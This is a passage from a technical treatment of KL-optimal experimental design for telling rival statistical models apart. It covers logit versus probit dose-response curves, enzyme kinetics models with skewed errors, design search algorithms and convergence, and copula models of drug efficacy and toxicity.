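Ponce de Leon and Atkinson took a different route in 1992, by extending T-optimality itself. The T-criterion is the residual sum of squares that remains after fitting the rival to the presumed-true model's noiseless responses. For yes-or-no data, the standard counterpart of the residual sum of squares is the *deviance*. It is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that reproduces every observed proportion exactly and the model actually fitted. If a proportion $y_i$ of the $m_i$ observations at test $x_i$ are "yes", and the fitted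 probability is $\hat\pi_i$, the deviance is

$$2\sum_i m_i\left[y_i\ln\frac{y_i}{\hat\pi_i}+(1-y_i)\ln\frac{1-y_i}{1-\hat\pi_i}\right].$$

To score a design, the experimenter computes the presumed-true model's probabilities at each design point, treats them as observed proportions, and fits the rival model to them by maximum likelihood. The remaining deviance measures how badly the rival fits without sampling noise. Ordinary regression software can fit the rival this way if it accepts fractional responses and weights.

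Ponce de Leon's thesis defines two *binary discrimination totals*, one for each choice of presumed-true model. Write $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ for the two models' probabilities of "yes" at test $x$. If model 1 is presumed true, the total is

$$\Delta_2(\xi,\theta_1)=\inf_{\theta_2}\sum_x\xi(x)\left[\pi_1\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}+(1-\pi_1)\ln\frac{1-\pi_1}{1-\pi_2}\right],$$

and if model 2 is presumed true, it is

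$$\Delta_1(\xi,\theta_2)=\inf_{\theta_1}\sum_x\xi(x)\left[\pi_2\ln\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}+(1-\pi_2)\ln\frac{1-\pi_2}{1-\pi_1}\right].$$

The subscript on $\Delta$ is the rival's number. Each bracket is the KL divergence between two distributions over the outcomes "yes" and "no". So $\Delta_2$ is the KL-criterion $I_{21}$, and $\Delta_1$ is $I_{12}$, the same criterion with the roles exchanged. With $n$ observations, the deviance is $2n$ times the total. Ponce de Leon and Atkinson therefore arrived at the two-outcome case of KL-optimality about fifteen years before the general criterion appeared.

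When the two probabilities are close, relative to their distance from 0 and 1, each bracket is approximately

$$\frac{(\pi_1-\pi_2)^2}{2\pi(1-\pi)},$$

with $\pi$ anywhere between them. This is the Gaussian formula again, except that the variance is now smaller in the tails, which is why they become useful.

### Three locally optimal designs

Ponce de Leon computed designs for three pairs of models. Two of the pairs include the complementary log-log curve, $\pi=1-\exp(-e^{\eta})$, which rises slowly from 0 and approaches 1 quickly. It can describe the chance that a sample of liquid contains at least one organism, when $x$ is the logarithm of the sample's volume. In the table below, the third column lists the tests and the fourth gives the presumed-true probability of "yes" at each.

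| Presumed true | Rival | Tests | Probability of "yes" | Shares | Nats per observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, $\eta=2+2x$ | Probit | −1.761, −0.239, 1.972 | 0.179, 0.821, 0.997 | 0.148, 0.249, 0.603 | 0.00185 |
| Complementary log-log, $\eta=0.5+x$ | Probit | −5.048, −1.076, 1.171 | 0.011, 0.430, 0.995 | 0.385, 0.240, 0.375 | 0.0172 |
| Complementary log-log, $\eta=1+3x$ | Logit | −1.406, −0.364, 0.269 | 0.039, 0.599, 0.998 | 0.259, 0.208, 0.533 | 0.0150 |

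The logit–probit design is close to Chambers and Cox's, although they started from the power of a hypothesis test. The best-fitting probit curve predicts "yes" probabilities of 0.2032, 0.7968 and 0.9994 at the three tests, against 0.1791, 0.8209 and 0.9974 for the logit curve. The gap is 0.024 at the two lower tests and only 0.002 at the top one. By squared error, the top test would be about 140 times less informative than either of the others. But the KL divergence is the same at all three, 0.00185 nats, because at the top test the logit model predicts more than four times as many "no" responses as the probit model.

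The optimality check requires this equality. It also qualifies Chambers and Cox's explanation, since an observation at a lower dose contributes as much to the criterion as one at the highest dose. A probit curve can pass exactly through any two of the three probabilities, so removing any one of the three doses would reduce the criterion to zero.

The values in the last column are small because the rival model can fit the presumed-true curve very closely. At 0.00185 nats per observation, the expected log-likelihood ratio reaches $\ln 100$, or odds of 100 to 1, after about 2,500 observations. The cleaning robot's junction, at 0.368 nats per observation, would need 13. Ponce de Leon adds that such small values make the designs hard to compute, because the search has to be very accurate.

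Without the tails, the models would be even harder to tell apart. If the experimenter could only use tests where the logit model predicts probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, the best design would yield about 0.0004 nats per observation, and reaching the same odds would take more than 11,000 observations. This fits with the results of Chen and Tsurumi (2010), which Giles summarises. They compared five criteria for choosing between logit and probit models after collecting the data. None worked well when about half the responses were "yes". With less balanced data, two worked, but only with samples of at least 1,000.

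Because the optimal design relies on the tail, one or two animals that survive for an unrelated reason, such as a failed injection, could look like evidence for the logit model. With 1,000 observations, the design puts 603 at the top test, where the logit model predicts an average of 1.6 "no" responses and the probit model 0.4.

The experimenter can spread the observations more evenly if very low doses are also available. Both curves are symmetric about $x=-1$, so the mirror image of the design, with most observations at $x=-3.972$, is equally good. Ponce de Leon proves that any mixture of optimal designs is also optimal, so averaging these two gives an optimal design with four tests, at −3.972, −1.761, −0.239 and 1.972, and shares of about 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Like the four-test designs for the cubic, it can reveal kinds of misfit that three tests would miss.

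### Changing the presumption and the nominal values

When the probit model is assumed true and the logit is the rival, the thesis gives only a design based on a spread-out prior distribution over the probit parameters. This design has five test points, with 53 per cent of the observations at the highest. The thesis gives no locally optimal design for this case.

If the probit model is presumed true, the best local three-test design can be worked out from the optimality condition. It puts about 13, 23 and 64 per cent of the observations where the probit model predicts probabilities of roughly 0.21, 0.79 and 0.998. The criterion value is about 0.00145 nats, somewhat lower than before. The logit design from the table is still about 90 per cent efficient if the truth is the probit curve that best imitates the presumed logit curve. Presuming the wrong model therefore loses little efficiency here,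 as Chambers and Cox also found.

Aletti and colleagues prove that shifting or rescaling the tests shifts or rescales the KL-optimal design in the same way, as long as the models' parameters can absorb the change. Changing the nominal intercept and slope of the logit model therefore moves the three tests but leaves their shares and their probabilities of "yes" unchanged, provided that the range of tests is wide enough. For $\eta=x$ the tests would be at −1.52, 1.52 and 5.94. The experimenter needs to know which tests have about an 18, 82 and 99.7 per cent chance of a "yes". The last is hard to guess in advance, which is one reason for the Bayesian designs in the thesis and the sequential designs simulated in *Discrimination Between Two Binary Data Models. Sequentially Designed Experiments* (Müller and Ponce de Leon, 1993).

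### When the best design has one test

The models can also differ in the predictor instead of the curve. Aletti and colleagues compare two logistic models on the range from 0 to 1, with predictors

$$\eta_1=\beta_{01}+\beta_{11}x+\beta_{21}x^2,\qquad \eta_2=\beta_{12}x+\beta_{22}x^2 .$$

The rival is the larger model without its intercept, so the larger model has to be the one presumed true.

At $x=0$ the rival's predictor is zero whatever its parameters, so its predicted probability is 0.5. At any other $x$, the prediction depends on the parameters. The search algorithm quickly reached a design that puts every observation at $x=0$, which in effect tests whether the probability there is 0.5.

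Take $\eta_1=1+x+x^2$ as the nominal predictor. The true probability at $x=0$ is then $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.731$, and each observation yields

$$0.731\ln\frac{0.731}{0.5}+0.269\ln\frac{0.269}{0.5}=0.111\text{ nats}.$$

That is 60 times the value for the logit and probit curves, and about 42 observations would be enough for expected odds of 100 to 1.

No other design can do better. If the rival's parameters are $\beta_{12}=\beta_{22}=1$, its predictor is 1 below the true one at every $x$. The divergence is then 0.111 nats at $x=0$ and falls steadily to 0.031 at $x=1$, so every design's score is at most 0.111 nats. The best line in the cubic example limits the score in the same way.

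This argument depended on choosing suitable parameters for the rival. The usual optimality check takes them from the fit, but here every pair of values fits equally well because both parameters are multiplied by zero at $x=0$. With the pair (1, 1), the divergence never exceeds 0.111 and the design passes the check. With (0, 0), the rival predicts 0.5 everywhere and the divergence reaches 0.502 at $x=1$, so the same design appears to fail.

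Aletti and colleagues call a design *regular* if the rival has a single best fit under it, and *singular* otherwise. The check uses slopes to determine whether moving a small share of the observations to another test would raise the criterion. For a regular design, the slope towards test $x$ is the divergence at $x$ minus the criterion value. For a singular design, the slope depends on the smallest divergence at $x$ among the rival's best fits, because the best fit closest to the true model at $x$ determines the new criterion value. At $x=1$ some of the best fits match the true probability exactly, so moving observations there lowers the criterion, although the check with (0, 0) suggests a large gain.

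The same problem can cause the search algorithm to get stuck in a loop. The algorithm adds observations where the divergence from the current best fit is greatest. Once it reaches the one-test design, it may pick a poor pair of parameters and select $x=1$ as the next test. It then calculates that the best share of observations to put there is zero and returns to the same design. Aletti and colleagues report that their algorithm entered this loop.

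### Mixing in a regular design

Their remedy, *regularisation*, is to evaluate every design $\xi$ after mixing it with a small share $\gamma$ of a fixed regular design $\tilde\xi$:

$$I_\gamma(\xi)=I_{21}\big[(1-\gamma)\,\xi+\gamma\,\tilde\xi\,\big].$$

The mixture is always regular, so the rival has one best fit and the slopes are easy to compute. A design $\xi$ is optimal for the new criterion if, under that fit, no test's divergence exceeds the average over $\xi$.

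For the nominal predictor above, let $\tilde\xi$ divide its observations equally between $x=0.5$ and $x=1$, and set $\gamma=0.01$. The mixture has 99 per cent of the observations at $x=0$ and 0.5 per cent at each of the other tests. The rival can do nothing about its error at $x=0$, so its best fit matches the true predictor exactly at 0.5 and 1. That requires

$$0.5\beta_{12}+0.25\beta_{22}=1.75,\qquad \beta_{12}+\beta_{22}=3,$$

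and the only solution is $\beta_{12}=4$, $\beta_{22}=-1$. The difference between the predictors is now $(1-x)(1-2x)$. It equals 1 at $x=0$ and is smaller in size at every other test, and the divergence is also greatest at $x=0$, at 0.111 nats. The one-test design passes the check.

When Aletti and colleagues used the regularised criterion, their algorithm stopped at the same design after two rounds. Other choices of $\tilde\xi$ also led to that design. In general, regularisation guarantees only a nearly optimal design, which improves as $\gamma$ gets smaller. Because the KL-criterion is concave, replacing a share $\gamma$ of an optimal design with any other design reduces its efficiency by at most $\gamma$. An experimenter could therefore run the 99 per cent mixture, lose at most 1 per cent of the efficiency, and have at least a few observations away from zero.

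For the common generalised linear models, including the logit and probit models, a design is regular exactly when it lets the experimenter estimate all the rival's parameters. Any design with fewer tests than the rival has parameters is therefore singular. Aletti and colleagues recommend switching to the regularised criterion when the search reaches such a design or stalls at a singular design that has enough tests.

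## Two enzyme models with skewed errors

The speed of an enzyme reaction is never negative, and the scatter in its measurements may grow with the speed. A model with constant-variance Gaussian errors captures neither property, and Yousefi and Müller (2021) point out in *Impact of the error structure on the design and analysis* that simulations with such errors can produce negative speeds. They reanalysed 120 measurements of an enzyme reaction that a second drug slows down, first with Gaussian errors and then with log-normal ones. The logarithm of a log-normal variable is Gaussian, so the variable itself is always positive and skewed to the right. Most parameter estimates changed little, but the best designs for telling two kinds of inhibition apart changed a great deal.

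López-Fidalgo and colleagues demonstrated KL-optimality on a simpler enzyme problem. The rival is the Michaelis–Menten curve, and the presumed-true model adds a linear term to it:

$$\eta_1(x)=\frac{Vx}{K+x}+Fx,\qquad \eta_2(x)=\frac{V'x}{K'+x}.$$

The test $x$ is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, and ranges from 0.1 to 5. $V$ is the speed that the first term approaches at high concentrations, and $K$ is the concentration at which this term reaches half that speed. The nominal values are $V=K=F=1$. Setting $F=0$ in the larger model gives the rival, so the larger model must be the one presumed true.

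With these values the mean speed rises from 0.19 at $x=0.1$ to 5.83 at $x=5$. A Michaelis–Menten curve eventually levels off, but its free parameters can be chosen so that it is still rising at $x=5$. With $V'=13.7$ and $K'=7.6$, the two curves differ by at most 7.5 per cent over this range.

### The designs for log-normal and gamma errors

Suppose that the logarithm of the speed has the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every test and in both models. Taking logarithms then gives a Gaussian problem, and the divergence is

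$$D=\frac{\big[\ln\eta_1(x)-\ln\eta_2(x)\big]^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

It depends on the ratio of the two means, not on their difference. At the nominal values the ratio is

$$\frac{\eta_1(x)}{\eta_2(x)}=\frac{(2+x)(K'+x)}{V'(1+x)}.$$

As with the cubic, the quickest way to find the design is to look for the rival whose largest gap is smallest. The ratio is largest at the two ends of the range and smallest somewhere between them. The two ends are equal when $K'=7.6$, which puts the minimum at $x=\sqrt{6.6}-1=1.569$. Choosing $V'=13.7$ then makes the log-ratio 0.0716 at both ends and −0.0716 at the minimum. These three points are the test points, and the least-squares conditions put half the observations at 1.569, 29.4 per cent at 0.1 and 20.6 per cent at 5.

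For $\sigma=1$ the criterion is $0.0716^2/2=0.00257$ nats, so about 1,800 observations are needed for expected odds of 100 to 1. An experiment with this $\sigma$ is very noisy, since the standard deviation is 131 per cent of the mean. Halving $\sigma$ would quadruple the criterion and leave the design unchanged. In Yousefi and Müller's data, $\sigma$ was about 0.5.

The gamma distribution is also positive and skewed to the right. If both models have the same shape parameter $k$, the divergence is

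$$D=k\,(\rho-1-\ln\rho),\qquad \rho=\eta_1(x)/\eta_2(x).$$

This again depends only on the ratio of the means. When $\rho$ is close to 1, it is approximately $k(\ln\rho)^2/2$, so a gamma distribution with $k=1$ should give almost the same design as a log-normal one with $\sigma=1$. The script *demo Section341* in Ping-Yang Chen's package for discrimination designs confirms this, finding the same three tests for both distributions. The gamma shares are 28.7, 51.2 and 20.1 per cent, and the criterion value is 0.00256 nats.

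These designs were recomputed. Dette, Guchenko and Melas (2015) obtained the same log-normal design in *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* and noted that their results differ slightly from those published in 2007.

### Earlier criteria as special cases

T-optimality and the deviance criterion for generalised linear models, such as the logit and probit, are both special cases of KL-optimality. So is Uciński and Bogacka's version of T-optimality, which allows Gaussian variances $v_1^2$ and $v_2^2$ that depend on the test and the model. The divergence is then

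$$D=\frac12\left[\frac{(\eta_1-\eta_2)^2}{v_2^2}+\frac{v_1^2}{v_2^2}-\ln\frac{v_1^2}{v_2^2}-1\right].$$

If the two variances are equal at a test, only the first term remains, which is the squared gap between the means in units of the variance. If the variances differ, the other terms add up to a positive number, so the difference in scatter can separate the two models even where their means are equal.

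López-Fidalgo and Tommasi also relate the KL-criterion to the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a model by its log-likelihood with a penalty for each parameter. In large samples, each observation adds twice the KL-criterion to the expected difference between the two models' AIC scores, apart from the penalties.

### Finding a design step by step

Few pairs of models can be solved by hand like the log-normal one. López-Fidalgo and colleagues therefore adapted Atkinson and Fedorov's search algorithm, which improves a starting design by one test at a time:

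1. Fit the rival to the presumed-true model under the current design $\xi_s$, by minimising the average divergence.
2. With that fit held fixed, find the test $x_s$ where the divergence is largest.
3. Divide the current criterion value by that largest divergence. The result is a lower bound on the design's efficiency, as in the cubic example. Stop if the bound exceeds a target such as 0.99.
4. Otherwise take a share $\alpha_s$ of the observations from the existing tests, in proportion to what they have, give it to $x_s$, and return to step 1.

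For the log-normal problem with $\sigma=1$, suppose the starting design puts a third of the observations at each of $x=0.1$, 2.5 and 5. The best-fitting rival then has $K'=7.25$ and $V'=13.6$, and the criterion is 0.00168 nats. The largest divergence from this rival is 0.00545 nats, at $x=1.5$. The lower bound on the design's efficiency is therefore 0.00168/0.00545, or 31 per cent, and its actual efficiency is 65 per cent. Putting about a third of the observations at $x=1.5$ raises the criterion to 0.00228 nats and the efficiency to 89 per cent.

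One step achieves most of the improvement, but the rest takes much longer. The optimal design doesn't use the test at 2.5, but the algorithm can't remove it. Each step only shrinks its share, by the same factor as the other old shares. The search also tends to add several tests close to 1.57 instead of just one. Aletti and colleagues recommend merging tests that are very close together and dropping those with tiny shares.

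The algorithm was timed on a Gaussian problem with a known answer, distinguishing a cubic from a quadratic on the range from −1 to 1. The optimal design is the symmetric four-test design that also separates a cubic from a straight line. The algorithm needed 107 iterations to reach an efficiency bound of 0.99 and 384 to reach 0.995. On the wider range from −2 to 6, it needed 430 iterations to reach a bound of only 0.95. Stretching the range only stretches the optimal design, so the extra iterations are purely a numerical difficulty. An experimenter can therefore solve the problem on whichever scale is easier and convert the tests afterwards.

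The algorithm is also slow on the enzyme models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid algorithms for generating optimal designs for discriminating multiple nonlinear models*, ran it from 50 random starts with 200 iterations each. Every run ended short of the optimum, at an efficiency between 91 and 98 per cent. Their own method, which moves a swarm of candidate designs towards the best ones found so far, reached the optimum in 49 of 50 runs for log-normal errors and 48 of 50 for gamma errors. But its worst runs ended at an efficiency of about 15 per cent, so checking the bound is worthwhile whichever method produced the design.

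Dette, Guchenko and Melas sped up the search by adding every local peak of the divergence at once and then recalculating all the shares, which lets unwanted tests drop out. One version of their method was 25 to 120 times faster on the enzyme models. Schmid, Seufert and colleagues (2026) also recalculate the whole design in every round in *An adaptive discretization algorithm for locally optimal experimental design with constraints*, which addresses problems with limits on cost or time. They attribute the older approach's slowness to steps that zigzag between tests near the optimum.

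### When the algorithm converges

The search can't get stuck at a merely local maximum, because the KL-criterion is concave. For any fixed rival parameters, the average divergence is linear in the shares. The criterion is the minimum of these linear functions over all rival parameters, and a minimum of linear functions is always concave. If a design isn't optimal, moving it in a straight line towards an optimal design raises the criterion.

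But concavity doesn't guarantee that the steps lead to the optimum. The 2007 paper gave no rule for the size of $\alpha_s$ and no proof of convergence. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi list the usual conditions: the sizes must tend to zero, their sum must be infinite, and the sum of their squares must be finite. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy all three. They shrink enough for the design to settle, but slowly enough that it doesn't stop before it reaches the optimum. Aletti and colleagues instead choose the $\alpha_s$ that raises the criterion most, and they prove that the designs then converge to the set of optimal ones if each design in the sequence is regular and the criterion is continuous. For the common generalised linear models, it is enough to start from a design from which all the rival's parameters can be estimated.

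Continuity means that a small change in a design causes only a small change in its score. Aletti and colleagues show by counterexample that this can fail even when the divergence varies smoothly with the test. On the range from 0 to 1, they let the divergence be $(\beta+1)x^\beta$ for rival parameters $\beta$ above 1. A design spread evenly over the whole range scores 1 whatever the value of $\beta$. If the design stops just short of 1, a very large $\beta$ puts nearly all the divergence in the gap that the design leaves out. Because the score is the worst case over $\beta$, it drops to zero however small the gap is.

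Two conditions rule this out. First, the divergence from any given rival may change only at a limited rate as the test changes. Second, there must be a ceiling $M$ such that, whenever some rival parameters give a divergence above $M$ at some test, other parameters give a divergence that is no larger at every test and never exceeds $M$. The log-normal enzyme problem meets both conditions. If a Michaelis–Menten curve lies far below the presumed-true curve at one test, it lies below that curve at every test, and raising $V'$ brings it closer everywhere.

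### Error probabilities and Stein's lemma

If the presumed-true model holds, the log-likelihood ratio between it and the best-fitting rival is about $n\,I_{21}(\xi)$ for a large number $n$ of observations. A KL-optimal design maximizes $I_{21}(\xi)$, so this ratio grows as fast as possible with $n$.

Stein's lemma, a result from information theory, turns this growth rate into an error probability. Consider tests that accept the presumed-true model with some fixed probability, say 90 per cent, when it is correct. Among these, the best test will wrongly accept it when the rival is correct with a probability that shrinks roughly like

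$$e^{-n\,I_{21}(\xi)}.$$

The basic lemma applies to two fully specified distributions. For well-behaved families of rivals, the same rate holds for the rival parameters that are hardest to rule out.

In most applications the rival is the null hypothesis, as the straight line was for the cubic. KL-optimality then governs how fast the false-positive rate falls with the number of observations when power is fixed. Experimenters usually fix the false-positive rate instead, at 5 per cent, and want high power. The probability of missing a true departure then shrinks at a rate set by the divergence in the other direction, $D(p_2\|p_1)$. At the cleaning robot's junction, with the charger hypothesis presumed true and the dirt hypothesis as the null, that rate is 0.511 nats per observation, compared with the 0.368 that the KL-criterion uses.

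The distinction disappears for Gaussian errors with a common variance, because the two divergences are then equal. It also matters little when the models are close together, because the divergences are then nearly equal. López-Fidalgo and Tommasi's statement that the criterion accounts for the power of the likelihood ratio test is best read in this sense.

Even for the right kind of error, the rate is a poor guide to the error probability in a small sample. For the log-normal enzyme design with 2,000 observations, $\sigma=1$ and the rival fixed at its best-fitting parameters, the exponent is 5.13, which suggests a false-positive probability of about $e^{-5.13}\approx 0.006$. The exact probability is 0.0007 at 50 per cent power and 0.027 at 90 per cent power. Stein's lemma gives the same rate in both cases because it ignores any factor that changes more slowly than an exponential. The KL-criterion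 also uses only the average of the log-likelihood ratio, so it can't distinguish two designs that have the same average but different scatter around it. In practice, the rival's parameters also have to be estimated from the data.

Lanteri, Leorato and colleagues (2022), in *Designing to detect heteroscedasticity in a regression model*, give an example in which the KL-optimal design is not the most powerful. In both models the mean is a straight line in $x$, which runs from 0 to 1. The variance is constant in the rival model and $e^{\gamma x}$ in the presumed-true model. For $\gamma=1$ the KL-optimal design puts 58 per cent of the observations at $x=0$ and the rest at $x=1$. In simulations with 25 observations, this design detected the changing variance in 37.8 per cent of runs, compared with 40.9 per cent for an even split between the two points. Each design had 10,000 runs, so the difference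 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lanteri and colleagues also prove that this disadvantage disappears in large samples. If $\gamma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the KL-optimal design approaches the even split, which maximises the test's noncentrality parameter. With 400 observations and $\gamma=0.25$, the test detected the change in 43.3 per cent of runs under the KL-optimal design and 42.0 per cent under the even split.

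### How much the error law matters

KL-optimality requires the experimenter to specify the error distribution as well as the two curves. Dette, Guchenko and Melas tested how much efficiency a design loses when that distribution is wrong, using two exponential growth curves on the range from 0 to 10. They averaged the criterion over 25 combinations of nominal values, then evaluated the design for normal errors under three log-normal distributions. It was 97.8 per cent efficient when the variance was constant, 95.3 per cent when the variance of the logarithm was constant, and 90.8 per cent when the variance grew exponentially with the mean. They concluded that designs for normal errors are rather robust.

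*Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models* (Dette, Guchenko and colleagues, 2018) reached a less reassuring conclusion with the enzyme models. It compared the T-optimal design with the KL-optimal design for log-normal errors with variance 0.1 at every test. The table below also includes the designs for a constant variance of the logarithm and for gamma errors.

| Error law | Tests | Shares |
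|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance (T-optimal) | 0.508, 2.992, 5 | 0.580, 0.298, 0.122 |
| Log-normal, constant variance of 0.1 | 0.206, 2.826, 5 | 0.574, 0.308, 0.118 |
| Log-normal, constant variance of the logarithm | 0.1, 1.569, 5 | 0.294, 0.500, 0.206 |
| Gamma, shape 1 | 0.1, 1.569, 5 | 0.287, 0.512, 0.201 |

The 2018 paper reports that the log-normal design in the second row is 24.7 per cent efficient under the T-criterion, and that the T-optimal design is 65.3 per cent efficient under the KL-criterion. The first figure is the search algorithm's lower bound on the efficiency. Fitting the Michaelis–Menten curve to the presumed-true means under the log-normal design leaves an average squared gap of 0.0041 and a largest squared gap of 0.0167, and the bound is the first divided by the second. The average squared gap for the T-optimal design is 0.00775, so the log-normal design's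 efficiency is 0.0041/0.00775, or 53 per cent. The T-optimal design's efficiency under log-normal errors is also higher than published, at about 85 per cent.

(The published log-normal design equalises the divergence at its three tests only if the two models change places in the formula. With the presumed-true model first, the best shares are nearer 63, 26 and 11 per cent, but the published design is still about 99 per cent efficient.)

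The corrected losses are smaller but still much larger than those for the growth curves, mainly because the enzyme's mean varies over a wider range. The growth curve's mean only doubles, from 1 to 2, while the enzyme's mean speed increases 31-fold. With a constant variance of 0.1, the standard deviation is 166 per cent of the mean at $x=0.1$ and 5 per cent at $x=5$. The log-normal distribution is therefore extremely skewed at the lowest concentrations and almost normal at the highest, so replacing it with a normal one changes how informative some tests are relative to others. Averaging over many nominal values may also have made the growth-curve designs less sensitive.

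A design can lose far more efficiency from a change in how the variance depends on the mean than from a change in the shape of the distribution. The T-optimal enzyme design is only 15 per cent efficient if the variance of the logarithm is constant, and the design for that law is only 6 per cent efficient if the errors are normal with constant variance. With constant variance, equal absolute gaps between the models' mean speeds are equally easy to detect, while with constant variance of the logarithm, equal percentage gaps are. At $x=0.1$ the mean speed is so low that even a large percentage gap is a tiny absolute one. The log-normal and gamma designs in the last two rows are almost interchangeable because both laws make the standard deviation proportional to the mean.

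A toxicology example fits this explanation. Chen and colleagues computed designs for several dose-response curves of fetal weight in rats, in which the mean falls by at most about a quarter. For one pair of curves, the best doses to test were 0, 468 and 1,064 mg/kg with normal errors and 0, 487 and 1,065 mg/kg with log-normal errors. When the mean changes so little, assuming a constant standard deviation is nearly the same as assuming one proportional to the mean.

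Taisuke Otsu proposed a way to assume less in 2008. The experimenter specifies the full distribution only for the presumed-true model, and for the rival only the mean curve. The rival's distribution can then be any that has the required mean and the same range of possible responses, and the criterion uses the one closest to the presumed-true distribution. If $f_1$ is the presumed-true density, the closest density with mean $\eta_2$ is

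$$f_2(y)=\frac{f_1(y)}{1+\lambda\,(y-\eta_2)},$$

where the number $\lambda$ makes the density integrate to 1. Dette, Guchenko and colleagues prove that this semi-parametric criterion leads back to the T-optimal design whenever the presumed-true errors are symmetric, bounded and have the same distribution at every test. T-optimality therefore doesn't depend on errors being exactly Gaussian.

For the enzyme models with slightly truncated log-normal errors, the semi-parametric design has tests at 0.454, 2.961 and 5, with shares of 53, 34 and 13 per cent. The paper gives the design's efficiency under the T-criterion as 74.1 per cent, but this is again the lower bound, and the actual efficiency is about 97 per cent. The semi-parametric method is harder to compute than ordinary KL-optimality because it needs a value of $\lambda$ for every test and every set of rival parameters. Dette and his co-authors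 applied the optimality check to one of the designs that Otsu published as optimal and found that it was 0.6 per cent efficient.

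## Two models of a four-outcome drug response

A new drug can work or not, and can harm the patient or not, so each patient in a dose-finding trial has one of four outcomes: both effects, efficacy only, toxicity only or neither. *Optimal design to discriminate between rival copula models* (Deldossi, Osmetti and Tommasi, 2019) uses KL-optimality to compare two models that agree on how often each effect occurs and differ only in how the two effects are associated. Among published applications of KL-optimality, this is the closest to an agent choosing among several actions.

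The disagreement matters because clinicians want the dose that gives the most patients efficacy without toxicity. That dose depends on how often the two effects occur in the same patient, which can't be calculated from the rate of each effect alone.

### The two models

A copula is a function that takes the separate probabilities of two events and returns the probability that both happen. It lets a statistician model each response on its own and then choose how the two responses depend on each other.

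Let $\pi_1$ be the probability of efficacy and $\pi_2$ the probability of toxicity at dose $x$, on a scale from −1 (lowest) to 1 (highest). With a copula $C$, the four outcomes have probabilities

$$p_{11}=C(\pi_1,\pi_2),\quad p_{10}=\pi_1-p_{11},\quad p_{01}=\pi_2-p_{11},\quad p_{00}=1-\pi_1-\pi_2+p_{11},$$

where the first subscript stands for efficacy and the second for toxicity. The two rivals are the Clayton and Gumbel copulas:

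$$C_{\text{Cl}}=\big(\pi_1^{-\theta}+\pi_2^{-\theta}-1\big)^{-1/\theta},\qquad C_{\text{G}}=\exp\Big\{-\big[(-\ln\pi_1)^{\theta}+(-\ln\pi_2)^{\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}\Big\}.$$

In both the Clayton and Gumbel copulas, a larger $\theta$ means stronger dependence between the two effects. The Clayton copula makes this dependence strongest where both effects are rare, and the Gumbel copula makes it strongest where both are common.

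The worked example comes from a short conference paper by the same three authors, *An evaluation of KL-optimum designs to discriminate between rival copula models*, from 2018. Its nominal values give

$$\ln\frac{\pi_1}{1-\pi_1}=1+1.5x-3x^2,\qquad \ln\frac{\pi_2}{1-\pi_2}=2.5+5x,$$

with $\theta=8$ for Clayton and $\theta=5$ for Gumbel. These two values correspond to the same overall strength of dependence, a Kendall's tau of 0.8. (Kendall's tau compares two random draws of a pair of continuous variables. It is the probability that both variables rank the draws in the same order, minus the probability that they rank them in opposite orders.)

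With these values, the dose most likely to give efficacy without toxicity is about −0.22 under the Clayton model and −0.62 under the Gumbel model.

### The divergence at one dose

With four outcomes, the KL divergence is a sum of four terms. The stated parameters give these probabilities at the two doses that turn out to matter:

| Dose | Model | Both | Efficacy only | Toxicity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
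| −0.793 | Clayton | 0.1112 | 0.00021 | 0.0765 | 0.8121 |
| −0.793 | Gumbel | 0.1005 | 0.01090 | 0.0872 | 0.8014 |
| −0.050 | Clayton | 0.7074 | 0.00713 | 0.1972 | 0.0882 |
| −0.050 | Gumbel | 0.7144 | 0.00011 | 0.1902 | 0.0952 |

At −0.050, with the Clayton model true, the four terms in the order of the table are

$$-0.00698+0.02955+0.00714-0.00675=0.0230\text{ nats}.$$

Nearly all of this divergence comes from efficacy without toxicity, an outcome that fewer than one patient in a hundred will show. It is about 63 times as probable under the Clayton model as under the Gumbel model at this dose, so a single such patient is strong evidence for the Clayton model. If the Gumbel model is true, such patients almost never appear, and the divergence is only 0.0070 nats.

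At −0.793 the pattern reverses. Efficacy alone is about 51 times as probable under Gumbel as under Clayton. The divergence is 0.0335 nats if Gumbel is true and 0.0112 nats if Clayton is true.

These figures hold both values of $\theta$ fixed, but the KL-criterion lets the rival's $\theta$ vary, and then no single dose can separate the models. Both models have the same rates of efficacy and toxicity, so the copula determines only one free number at each dose, $p_{11}$, and the rival's $\theta$ can be chosen to match it. A Gumbel copula reproduces all four Clayton probabilities exactly with $\theta=2.2$ at dose −0.050 and with $\theta=15.8$ at dose −0.793. No single value of $\theta$ works at both doses, so two doses are enough to separate the models.

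### Designing for both directions at once

Neither copula is a special case of the other, and nothing singles out one of them as the natural model to presume true. Deldossi and colleagues therefore compute the criterion both ways. Write $I_{\text{G,Cl}}$ for the criterion with Clayton presumed true and Gumbel as the rival, and $I_{\text{Cl,G}}$ for the reverse. They find the best design for each, turn both criteria into efficiencies, and choose the design that maximises the weighted geometric mean

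$$\Phi(\xi)=\left[\frac{I_{\text{G,Cl}}(\xi)}{\max I_{\text{G,Cl}}}\right]^{\gamma}\left[\frac{I_{\text{Cl,G}}(\xi)}{\max I_{\text{Cl,G}}}\right]^{1-\gamma}.$$

The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the experimenter believes in each model. Dividing by the maximum stops the direction with the larger divergences from dominating. Because the efficiencies are multiplied, a design with zero efficiency in one direction scores zero overall when $0 < \gamma < 1$, however good it is in the other. A weighted average, the more common way to combine the two directions, doesn't have this property.

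For the example, the resulting design puts 47 per cent of patients at −0.793 and 53 per cent at −0.050. Deldossi and colleagues don't report the $\gamma$ behind it, but it can be compared with the two one-directional designs, calculated here. The best doses are near −0.70 and 0.08 if Clayton is presumed true, and about −0.88 and −0.15 if Gumbel is. Each of these designs is only about 55 per cent efficient if the other model is true. The compromise design's doses lie between theirs, and it keeps about 84 per cent efficiency if Clayton is true and 89 per cent if Gumbel is. Giving up some efficiency under the favoured model makes sense here, because presuming the wrong model loses much more.

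The method removes the need to pick a true model, but it still needs nominal parameter values for both. Each direction of the divergence assumes that one of the two models is true, so the method offers no protection if neither copula describes the patients' responses.

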